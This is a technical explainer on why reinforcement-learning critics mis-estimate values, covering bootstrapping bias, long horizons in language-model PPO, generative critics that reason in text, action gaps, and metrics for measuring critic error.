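Taking the maximum favors actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose four actions all have a true value of 0.30, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 0.35. If the same thing happens at every step, the excess doesn't cancel as errors with random signs would, but grows by about 0.05 per step and reaches 0.5 after ten.

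*Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. A PPO critic takes no maximum, so it avoids this source of error. But if an agent uses a critic to choose among several proposed actions, the estimate for the chosen action will tend to be too high for the same reason.

### A billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data can overcome these errors. The first task was a lock made of 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the true value of a state under the best policy is minus the number of steps left. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so missing data couldn't explain a failure.

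In a combination-lock task, one Q-network was trained with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets. Their TD errors were similar, but the one-step network's values were much further from the truth, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little, if at all.

The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks. In two, a robot arm solves a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In another, an arm arranges eight cubes, and in the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Scripted controllers pressed buttons, moved cubes and walked at random, which produced up to a billion recorded steps per task. The learner had to reach specified goals using only this data. To rule out other difficulties, Park and colleagues gave the learner the exact state instead of camera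 images and removed goals that might need generalisation beyond the data. Standard methods generally did well on versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

The table shows success rates on the two puzzles for an actor-critic method that keeps its policy close to the data. The two versions of the method have the same network size and differ mainly in the length of the target.

| Puzzle | Target | 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
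|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buttons | One-step | 17% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| 20 buttons | 25-step | 0% | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| 24 buttons | One-step | 9% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| 24 buttons | 25-step | 0% | 16% | 21% | 36% |

With one-step targets, a thousand times more data made almost no difference on the 20-button puzzle. Even with a billion steps of data, the method reached the easiest of the five goals in 79% of trials and never reached the other four. In the maze, with 100 million steps of data, 50-step targets raised success from 36% to 91%. With only a million steps, the longer targets did worse on the puzzles, though the researchers had tuned both versions on the largest data set.

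They also tried Transformers, larger batches, training five times as long, and networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the default size. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked as well as a shorter horizon across the tasks.

Bootstrapping error wasn't the only obstacle on the eight-cube task, where success stayed at 0% with either kind of target. It rose only when the policy also worked in stages, choosing an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it, and the best result was 36%. Long targets also bias the critic's estimates when the data come from a different policy, because they include the results of that policy's actions. They work best if those actions are nearly optimal over short stretches.

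In a companion essay, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park doubts that current Q-learning can handle problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, a figure that is Park's judgement and was not measured. Park expects methods like PPO to be much less affected by this limit because they don't depend on strict one-step updates. Park also points out that $n$-step targets reduce the number of bootstrapping rounds only by a constant factor.

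### Joining two halves

For tasks about reaching a goal, there is a way to bootstrap across much longer distances. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, estimate the value of getting from $s$ to $g$ by combining two shorter trips through an intermediate state $w$:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g).$$

Here the value is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route, so multiplying two values adds their distances. If every route is split in the middle, 4,000 steps need about 12 rounds of joining instead of 4,000 one-step updates. Taking the maximum over intermediate states would again tend to select overestimates, so the method considers only those that the recorded trajectory visited and replaces the strict maximum with a softer one.

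On the billion-step data sets, one-step TD learning succeeded in 3% of trials in the maze, 19% on the 20-button puzzle and 13% on the 24-button puzzle. Simple Monte Carlo regression reached 79%, 47% and 37%, and Transitive RL reached 79%, 97% and 51%. An $n$-step method did about as well as Transitive RL with $n$ tuned separately for each task.

Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean a smaller worst-case error. If joining two halves of a trip adds an error of up to $e$ to the estimated distance, on top of the errors already in the halves, a trip of $T$ steps can still accumulate an error of $(T-1)e$. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the number of rounds is.

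The order of the updates matters too. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) splits trajectories at their midpoints and learns the values of short segments before those of the long segments that depend on them. In the maze, it succeeded more than 1.7 times as often as Transitive RL. Reversing the order cut its success rate from 93% to 18%, probably because it then updated the long segments from outdated estimates. Another follow-up, *GTRL* (2026), combines this kind of splitting with temporal differences.

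Transitive RL assumes that actions have predictable results, and extending it to chance outcomes without bias is an open problem. It therefore can't simply replace a critic that predicts an agent's probability of success.

### Long answers from language models

PPO for language models usually treats each token as a step, so a long piece of reasoning can span thousands of steps. A common setting is $\lambda = 0.95$, which researchers carried over from simulated robots and video games. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, in the target for a token 200 positions earlier, so nearly all of that target comes from the critic's own estimates. The outcome can still influence those estimates over many updates, but only through estimates at later tokens, which add their own errors.

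In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw this setting fail on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model on problems in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

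Yuan and colleagues traced part of the failure to the critic's starting point. The critic began as a copy of a reward model that had been trained to score only complete answers and gave lower scores to unfinished ones. Its estimates therefore rose along the answer even when nothing had improved. If they rise by 0.001 per token, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ adds up the increases and gives an early token a spurious advantage of about 0.02. Tokens near the end get less, because fewer increases remain. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this bias toward early tokens.

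Their method, VC-PPO, modifies PPO by first training the critic on the outcomes of a fixed policy, then using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. In tests with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%.

VC-PPO's score dropped 12.5 points, to 29.4%, without separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The drop seems to come from extra noise in the policy's updates. It probably isn't evidence that a low $\lambda$ harms the critic, because the run's scores on AIME and on a set of science questions are identical to those of a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both.

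A successor from the same company, *VAPO* (2025), provides a better test of the critic's setting. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a method without a critic. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Same λ rule for policy, but no separate λ = 1 for the critic | 33 |
| No adjustment of the policy's λ to answer length | 45 |
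| No pretraining of the critic | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

*VAPO* attributes the fall to 33 to the decay of the reward signal. The components depend on each other, since the losses from removing each one separately add up to far more than the total gain over PPO.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ brings back the full variance of the outcome, and the critic's target for each token is again a single pass or fail. Yuan and colleagues argue that a critic tolerates such noise better than a policy does, because regression averages it out. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, they varied the policy's $\lambda$ and got AIME scores of 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. If the critic is accurate and all tokens have equal influence, the variance of the first token's advantage in a 10,000-token answer is about 1,000 times lower at $\lambda = 0.95$ than at $\lambda = 1$.

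Relying on the critic's later estimates lowers the variance but can bias the policy's update. Yuan and colleagues say that using any value function in this update adds no bias, which is true of the baseline $\hat V(s_t)$. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, the target also contains estimates for later prefixes, which depend on the chosen action. If the critic overrates the prefixes that follow a certain action, training will favour that action.

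Even with the length adjustment in *VAPO*, the credit for early tokens still depends almost entirely on how well the critic distinguishes one early prefix from the next. For an answer of $l$ tokens, *VAPO* sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, which is 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The final reward has substantial direct weight over roughly the last 5% of the answer, whatever its length, but at the first token its weight is only about two billionths.

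## What a critic network can represent

Even with plenty of outcomes and well-chosen targets, a critic can still be wrong because its network can't express the true values or because training fails to find weights that express them.

### Three sources of error

Let $L(f)$ be the expected squared error of a critic $f$ on new outcomes. Let $V_{\mathcal F}$ be the best critic that any setting of the network's weights can produce, $V_n$ the one that best fits the $n$ training outcomes, and $\hat V$ the one that training returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a learned model into three parts:

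$$L(\hat V)-L(V^{\pi}) = \underbrace{L(V_{\mathcal F})-L(V^{\pi})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(V_n)-L(V_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\hat V)-L(V_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The randomness of the outcomes cancels on the left, which leaves the average squared distance between the critic and the true value.

| Error | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | No setting of the weights gives the true values | A network that can compute more |
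| Estimation | Too few independent outcomes | More outcomes |
| Optimisation | Training stops at poor weights | A different loss, learning rate or training length |

A larger network usually has a lower approximation error, but its estimation error can be higher when it is trained on the same outcomes. A single measurement of a critic's error gives only the sum of the two errors.

### Values that take many steps to compute

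An ordinary critic turns a prefix into a number in one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the network's layers. Each layer performs many operations at once, but the number of layers is fixed. If a value depends on a long chain of intermediate results, the network may not have enough layers to compute it in one pass.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs a task in which the value is harder to compute than the result of an action or a good policy. The agent gets a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each action picks a gate, and if the gate's inputs are known, the environment fills in its output. The agent earns a reward if the last gate outputs 1. Predicting the result of an action is easy because it involves only one gate, and a good policy can simply keep picking gates whose inputs are known.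 But to compute the value before the first step, a critic has to evaluate the whole circuit.

Evaluating a circuit is *P-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that no method can solve such problems in a fixed number of parallel stages. If so, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent these values for circuits of every size. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to language-model critics in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They predict that enlarging a single-pass critic will help little, but that letting it write out its reasoning will help more. Each written token becomes input for the next pass, so a critic that writes enough tokens can carry out any polynomial-time computation.

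The result applies to exact values in the worst case, as circuits grow and the number of layers stays fixed. For circuits of any one size, a large enough network can represent the values, and larger language models usually have more layers. Approximate values can also be much easier to represent. For a policy that picks gates at random, success on a long chain of gates is so rare that always predicting 0 is almost exactly right. AlphaGo's value network needed only one pass per position to come close to the accuracy of playing the games out.

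Feng and Zhong's theorem is about the value of the best policy, while a PPO critic estimates the value of the current one. But the best policy in the circuit task is itself a simple, fixed policy, and its value is hard to compute, so estimating the value of a fixed policy can be hard too. The theorem doesn't establish whether the values of a real language model's policy are similarly hard to compute. Feng and Zhong also point out that values aren't the hardest part of every task. For example, if a task has complicated dynamics and no rewards, its values are all zero.

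### Larger critics with the same error

Shan and colleagues tested their prediction on a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, as it solved mathematics problems. They trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of its solutions. They chose the learning rate and training length separately for each size, and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. For reference values, they ran 16 continuations from each of 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems.

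The average error was nearly the same at every size, and at each size it varied sharply between seeds.

They then trained "generative" critics, which reason in text before giving a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Dividing the score by 10 gives the value. These critics judge segments of about 120 tokens and write about 300 tokens for each judgement. They first imitated reasoning written by GPT-5, and then learned from outcomes by reinforcement learning, with the reward

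$$1-(R-\hat v)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the score equals the success probability, which is also where the expected squared-error loss is lowest. The imitation stage was unnecessary for accuracy, since skipping it raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.056.

Generative critics had a lower error at every size, and their error fell as they got larger. It also varied less between seeds. The table compares the two kinds of critic in further tests. In the ranking test, the critic had to pick the best of several candidate segments, as judged by 32 continuations from each.

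| Test | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, problems like those in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, easier problems (MATH-500) | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, harder problems (AIME 2024) | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, science questions (GPQA) | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Best of 2 (chance 50%) | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Best of 4 (chance 25%) | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Best of 8 (chance 12.5%) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

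On problems like those in training, the standard critic was typically off by 0.26 and the generative critic by 0.23. Noise in the reference values accounts for at most 0.016 of each critic's squared error, so even the generative critic was typically off by at least 0.19. An advantage of +0.06 is far smaller than that error and smaller than the 0.1 between neighbouring scores.

The gains were larger on unfamiliar problems, but the errors in different rows aren't directly comparable. Even after training, the policies solved at most 30% of the AIME problems, so many of the true values there are probably close to 0, and a critic could do quite well by always predicting a low number. The ranking scores don't depend on the overall level of the predictions, which makes them better evidence that reasoning helps. Even a perfect critic would score below 100% because the continuations are noisy.

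### Why GPT-5 was a poor critic

GPT-5 estimated values poorly when Shan and colleagues simply asked for them, with a squared error of 0.164, or a typical miss of 0.40. The error fell to 0.129 when the prompt also gave the policy model's size and average success rate and asked GPT-5 to infer that model's abilities from its partial solution. For comparison, a critic that always answers 0.5 can't have a squared error above 0.25.

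GPT-5 may well be able to identify a correct step, but the value depends on whether a particular 8-billion-parameter model will finish the solution. Training on that model's outcomes provides this information. After training, the generative critic had a squared error of 0.051 with hints about the policy and 0.058 without them. The standard critic, which never received the hints, had an error of 0.067, so a little under half of the generative critic's advantage on familiar problems could come from the hints rather than from reasoning.

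### Training a policy with the generative critic

Shan and colleagues also used the generative critic to train Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps. The policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9%. VC-PPO, which uses a standard critic, averaged 50.9% over three runs, and GRPO, which has no critic, averaged 50.0%.

There was only one run with the generative critic, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.2%. Nearly all of the gain over VC-PPO came from two tests, AIME 2024 (3.8 points) and AMC 2023 (3.2 points). On the other four, the difference was half a point or less in either direction. Training with the generative critic also took about twice the total computation of VC-PPO and 4.5 times that of GRPO. It is unclear whether the other methods would have caught up with the same computation.

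### Other explanations for the flat error

We would expect a flat error across sizes if single-pass critics lacked expressive power, but too few outcomes or poor training could also produce it. The variation between seeds suggests poor training, because the seed doesn't change which functions a network can represent. An approximation error would set the same lower bound on the error in all ten runs.

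The number of outcomes may matter too. The longest runs used about 200,000 solutions, eight per problem in each batch. With eight outcomes, the estimate of a problem's starting value has a standard error of 0.18 at $p = 0.5$, and later prefixes usually have only one outcome each. The generative critics did better with no more data, but they may have needed fewer outcomes because they could use the underlying language model's reasoning abilities.

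The two kinds of critic also differed in more than reasoning. The standard critics learned by regression at every token, and the generative ones by reinforcement learning on segments. Changing the training recipe can improve a single-pass critic, as Li and colleagues showed by applying the loss at only a few positions. Wang and colleagues changed how the critic produces its output. Their network outputs a change at each token and adds these changes up on the log-odds scale:

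$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, a token that is twice as likely in attempts that will succeed as in attempts that will fail doubles the odds of success, raising a value of 0.30 to 0.46. With the same loss and a fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of a change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard critic. Both are close to chance, but the new critic improved on the standard one without reasoning in text. *Start Classifying* (2026) makes a different change, replacing regression with classification.

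Other results suggest that a larger critic can help. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that larger critics steadily raised the policy's best score. In *S3AC* (2026), a critic with 397 billion parameters reached a lower and more stable loss than one with 35 billion. But the larger critic also trained on more attempts (1.85 million versus 1.13 million), so size may not be the only reason.

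Separate evidence suggests that sequential computation helps. *floq* (2025) trains a critic that refines its estimate over several small steps, with supervision at each step, and more steps led to better policies. But *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) questions whether the repeated computation alone explains the gains.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs reasoning that can grow longer with the problem, while a real critic's reasoning is short. The generative critic uses about 300 tokens per judgement, which is too few to work through most of a solution with thousands of tokens left. Its better scores therefore probably come from checking the work so far and judging the problem's difficulty, not from simulating the rest of the attempt.

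A cleaner test would train the same single-pass networks on outcomes averaged over many continuations, which would remove most of the label noise. If the error stayed flat across sizes, a shortage of outcomes would no longer be a likely explanation.

### Long horizons and small gaps between actions

In *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018) trained networks on exact values in a small game. They studied the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and a worse one. If a critic's errors are larger than the gap, it may rank the actions wrongly.

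A simplified version of their three-state chain shows how the gap can shrink. From the left state, the agent can stay or move to the middle. From the middle, it can move to the end and collect a reward of 1. Moving immediately is worth $\gamma$, and staying for one step before moving is worth $\gamma^2$, so the gap is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. The gap falls from 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 0.0099 at $\gamma = 0.99$ because a one-step delay matters less to an agent that plans further ahead.

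More generally, suppose the agent can get from any state in a region to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. After a bad action, it can still reach the region's best state, whose value is $V_{\max}$, so the gap is at most

$$(1-\gamma^{D+1})\,V_{\max}.$$

For $D = 10$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, this is 0.69 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.10 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.011 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

The bound depends on the agent being able to undo the action. In another of the paper's examples, one action ends the attempt with a reward and the other ends it with nothing, so the gap between their values is the full reward at every $\gamma$. For a repair agent with $\gamma = 1$, opening an irrelevant file creates only a tiny gap unless steps are running out, but deleting a file that it can't replace creates a large one.

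In the game, an agent collects fruit on a 5 × 5 grid. Lehnert and colleagues trained a small and a larger network on the exact values of all 1,386,375 states, which ruled out estimation error. Both networks led to worse routes when $\gamma$ was very low or very high. The larger one did well over a much wider range of $\gamma$, so size helped here. Poor optimisation may also have contributed to the failures.

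A critic may fail because its gaps vary widely in size, not only because the gaps are small. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studied a chain of 50 states with features that could represent any value function exactly. Learning still failed at low $\gamma$ when neighbouring states shared features. Making all rewards, and therefore all gaps, 100 times larger made no significant difference. The paper attributes the failure to the uneven sizes of the gaps. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a gap 20 steps from the reward is about a million times smaller than one right next to it, and a network that fits the large gaps well can still get the small ones wrong.

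### Smoothing over sharp drops

One wrong step can ruin an attempt and make its true value drop suddenly. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, argue that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and will average over such drops. They offer no experiments, but Wang and colleagues measured a clear example in which a false claim lowered a solution's value by 0.992 while the PPO critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

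A critic can miss a drop in value even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose 80% of attempts take a correct step that leads to a value of 0.9, and 20% take a wrong step that leads to 0. The value before the step is then 0.72. If the critic can't distinguish the correct step from the wrong one, its best prediction after either is also 0.72. Its prediction therefore doesn't change, although the true value has risen by 0.18 or fallen by 0.72. Reasoning in text can help the critic detect the mistake. In one of Shan and colleagues' examples, the generative critic's score fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution.

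Training can add to the smoothing. Neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, so the network represents them similarly. If $h_t$ is the representation at token $t$ and the last layer computes $\hat V(s_t) = w^{\top}h_t$, the gradient for $w$ is

$$2\big(\hat V(s_t)-R\big)h_t.$$

When two prefixes have nearly the same $h_t$, an update that lowers one prediction lowers the other almost as much. Li and colleagues found that updates from nearby tokens were closely aligned, and those from distant tokens less so. During ordinary PPO training, their critic got better at distinguishing successful solutions from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each solution. When they applied the loss at only a few positions, the critic still got better at distinguishing solutions, and its predictions varied more within each one. Since the network was the same, it could represent more variation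 than ordinary training produced.

Li and colleagues also tested critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. As the grid grew, their predictions became smoother and less accurate. But the training settings stayed the same, so the critics may have had too little data or training for the larger grids.

### When the policy moves faster than the critic

During policy training, the values themselves keep changing. Suppose each policy update raises the value of a prefix by $c$, and the critic then closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between its estimate and the new value. The critic's error settles at

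$$\frac{c(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

With $c = 0.002$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the critic stays 0.038 too low. Doubling $\alpha$ reduces the error to 0.018 but also makes the critic more sensitive to noise in the latest outcomes.

If every prefix has the same lag, the differences between neighbouring steps are still correct. An uneven lag does more harm. For example, once the repair agent learns to format its edits properly, a critic that hasn't caught up gives too little credit for finding the bug.

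A common remedy is to train the critic faster than the policy. *T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times in trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. Explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11. A value of −39 means the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the outcomes, so the slower critic had probably barely begun to fit its targets. *T1* also trains the critic for one pass over a set of tasks before the main policy training begins.

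Lag doesn't explain all of a critic's errors. As Wang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, the critic's accuracy at predicting the direction of changes in value fell from 50.3% to 45.9%. But their standard critics were also close to chance when the policy was fixed, so they couldn't have been lagging behind it.

Another remedy is to describe the current policy in the critic's input. Shan and colleagues use a running average of the policy's recent scores. *$V_0$* (2026) goes further by giving the value model a record of the policy's performance, so it can predict values for a new policy without retraining. But it only predicts the value of the starting state, so it can't assign credit to steps within an attempt. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) estimates values for individual tokens through in-context learning, and reports that combining these values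 with standard reinforcement learning algorithms reliably improved on earlier methods.

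## How a critic's error is summarised

A critic has a separate error at every prefix, and researchers usually report a single number for all of them. The same critic can look good by one number and useless by another, because the common summaries measure different things:

| Summary | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Root-mean-square (RMS) value error | The typical distance between the prediction and the true value |
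| Worst-case error | The largest such distance at any prefix |
| Bellman error | The gap between the prediction at one step and the average prediction at the next |
| Brier score | The average squared distance between the prediction and the 0/1 outcome |
| Calibration error | The gap between predictions and actual success rates, among prefixes with similar predictions |
| Explained variance | The share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions account for |
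| Ranking accuracy | How often the better of two actions gets the higher prediction |

To compare them, suppose half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. Every attempt has 100 steps, which contribute equally to the outcome. Here are five possible critics:

- The perfect critic predicts the true value.
- The inflated critic adds 0.3 to every true value.
- The noisy critic adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.
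- The task-only critic recognises the task and nothing else, so it predicts 0.9 or 0.1 throughout.
- The constant critic always predicts 0.5.

The figures in the table are averages over all steps. The last column is for two actions whose values differ by 0.05, the typical effect of one step in a 100-step attempt with even odds. A tie counts as half right in that column.

| Critic | RMS value error | Bellman error | Brier score | Calibration error | Explained variance, all tasks | Explained variance, one task | Ranking accuracy |
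|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Inflated | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.135 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Noisy | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.055 | At most 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 64% |
| Task-only | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 50% |
| Constant | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

### Value error and its weighting

The mean squared value error is

$$\text{MSVE} = \sum_s d(s)\,\big(\hat V(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big)^2,$$

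where the weights $d(s)$ add up to 1. The RMS error is its square root. Most papers weight every step or token equally, which gives long attempts more influence. If failed attempts take 100 steps, successful ones take 20, and both are equally common, five sixths of the weight goes to failed attempts.

Equal weighting can also hide errors on early steps. A critic that is off by 0.3 on the first ten steps and by 0.02 on the other 90 has an RMS error of just under 0.10.

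An RMS error of 0.1 may sound small, but it is twice the typical step effect of 0.05. Whether it spoils a comparison depends on how similar the errors are for the two actions. If each error has standard deviation $e$ and the two have correlation $r$, the error in the difference has standard deviation

$$e\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

If a critic's value estimates have an RMS error of $e = 0.1$ and its errors on two actions are unrelated, the estimated difference between the actions has an RMS error of 0.14, and the critic correctly ranks actions 0.05 apart only 64% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the RMS error of the difference is 0.014 and the ranking is almost always right, although the RMS error of each estimate is still 0.1.

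Errors of the same size can also differ in importance. Sajed and colleagues give the example of a task with a cost of 1 per step, where one state has a value of −1,000 and another −1. Predictions of −990 and −11 are both off by 10, but the first is nearly right and the second is far off. They propose a relative error with a cap:

$$\min\left(c,\ \frac{|\hat V(s)-V^{\pi}(s)|}{|V^{\pi}(s)|+\tau}\right).$$

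The constant $\tau$ keeps the ratio from growing very large when the true value is near zero, and $c$ keeps a few very bad predictions from dominating the average. For success probabilities, relative error matters most when success is rare. If a prefix has a value of 0.01 and the critic predicts 0.02, the absolute error is only 0.01, but the prediction is twice the true chance of success.

The worst-case error gives a stronger guarantee than any average. If no prediction is off by more than $e$, the critic correctly ranks every pair of actions whose values differ by more than $2e$. But we can't establish a bound on the worst-case error by sampling. If 256 random prefixes contain no error above 0.3, as many as 1.2% of all prefixes could still have one (at 95% confidence).

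### Measuring value error with continuations

Measuring value error requires the true values, which we have to estimate. Sajed and colleagues sample a set of states, run many continuations from each, and store the averages, so they can test any number of critics against the same reference values. They prove a bound on how far the measured error can be from the true error, accounting for the limited number of states, continuations that stop early, and noise in the reference values. They advise against using a large trained model as the reference, because critics that make similar mistakes may look more accurate than they are.

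While a policy is training, its reference values go out of date with every update, so *Trust the Critic More* (2026) measures them again at each checkpoint. It takes recent attempts at 256 problems, cuts each attempt at a random point between 5% and 95% of its length, and runs 16 continuations from there. The problems differ between checkpoints, so the results don't show whether the critic improved on a fixed set.

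Noise in the reference values makes a critic look worse than it is. If each prefix has $n$ continuations with an average outcome of $\bar v$, subtracting $\bar v(1-\bar v)/(n-1)$ from the squared error at each prefix corrects the average squared error, but not the largest error. If all 256 prefixes had a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would have a largest measured error of about 0.36 with 16 continuations per prefix.

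### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

The Bellman error needs no reference values, because it compares the critic with itself:

$$\varepsilon(s) = \hat V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r+\gamma\hat V(s')\big].$$

If it is zero at every state that the policy can reach, the values are correct. But a small Bellman error doesn't imply a small value error, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* Let $\Delta(s)$ be the value error at $s$. Then

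$$\varepsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta(s')],$$

so errors with the same sign at neighbouring steps cancel. The inflated critic's Bellman error is zero until the last step, where it is 0.3, and the average over 100 steps is 0.003. The noisy critic's errors don't cancel, so its Bellman error is more than 25 times larger, although its values are closer to the truth. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

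A second problem is that, when data are missing, a critic can have no Bellman error and still be wrong. Suppose every reward is zero, so all true values are zero, and the data contain a step from state A to state B but nothing after B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that assigns 99 to A and 100 to B has no Bellman error on these data.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. They trained one network to minimise the Bellman error directly and another with repeated updates towards a temporarily frozen copy of itself. The table shows the results for a humanoid robot. In the noisy data, half the actions were random and the rest had added noise. The value error is relative to the average true value.

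| Training method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Relative value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | From the policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Repeated updates | From the policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Direct minimisation | Noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Repeated updates | Noisy | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, the method with the smaller Bellman error had six times the value error. The Bellman error is more useful for following one method during training than for comparing methods. When the data came from the policy, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among networks trained with the same method.

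These simulations had predictable transitions, so one observed step was enough to calculate the Bellman error. When an agent's actions have random results, one step gives only the TD error, which includes the effect of chance. The average squared TD error can't distinguish the perfect critic from the task-only one. For a task with success rate $p$, the perfect critic's TD errors are its changes in value, and their squares add up to $p(1-p)$ on average. The task-only critic has no TD error until the last step, where its expected squared error is also $p(1-p)$.

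### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score needs only finished attempts. Like the squared-error loss, it includes the unavoidable randomness, $V(1-V)$, on top of the squared value error. When two critics predict the same attempts, the randomness cancels in expectation, so the difference between their Brier scores estimates the difference in squared value error. A single Brier score is hard to interpret because a perfect critic scores 0.25 at prefixes with a value of 0.5, and a critic that always guesses 0.5 gets the same score on any data.

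Some papers, such as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), compute the Brier score against success rates from repeated continuations instead of single outcomes. With 16 continuations, a perfect critic would score about 0.016 at a value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a single outcome. That paper also reports a "positive" Brier score that counts only overestimates, which is useful when an agent acts on the highest prediction.

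Calibration asks whether predictions of 0.7 come true 70% of the time. The usual summary, *expected calibration error*, sorts predictions into $B$ bins and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average prediction}_b - \text{success rate}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions are in bin $b$. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a predictor that always returns the average success rate has an error of zero. In the example, the task-only and constant critics are both perfectly calibrated.

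Errors at different distances from the outcome can also cancel within a bin. If predictions of 0.6 come true 50% of the time early in an attempt and 70% of the time near the end, the bin can look perfectly calibrated.

Calibration is comparatively easy to fix. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used 100 labels to reduce the calibration error of a model that judges whether individual steps are correct from 0.073 to 0.011. But rescaling predictions without changing their order can't improve a critic's ranking of actions.

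### Explained variance within and across tasks

Explained variance is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R-\hat V)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

Half the attempts across all tasks in the example succeed, so the outcomes have variance 0.25. Subtracting the task-only critic's prediction leaves a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ on both kinds of task, so the critic's explained variance is $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$. But its prediction never changes during an attempt, so it can't rank the steps within one. Its explained variance on any single task is also zero.

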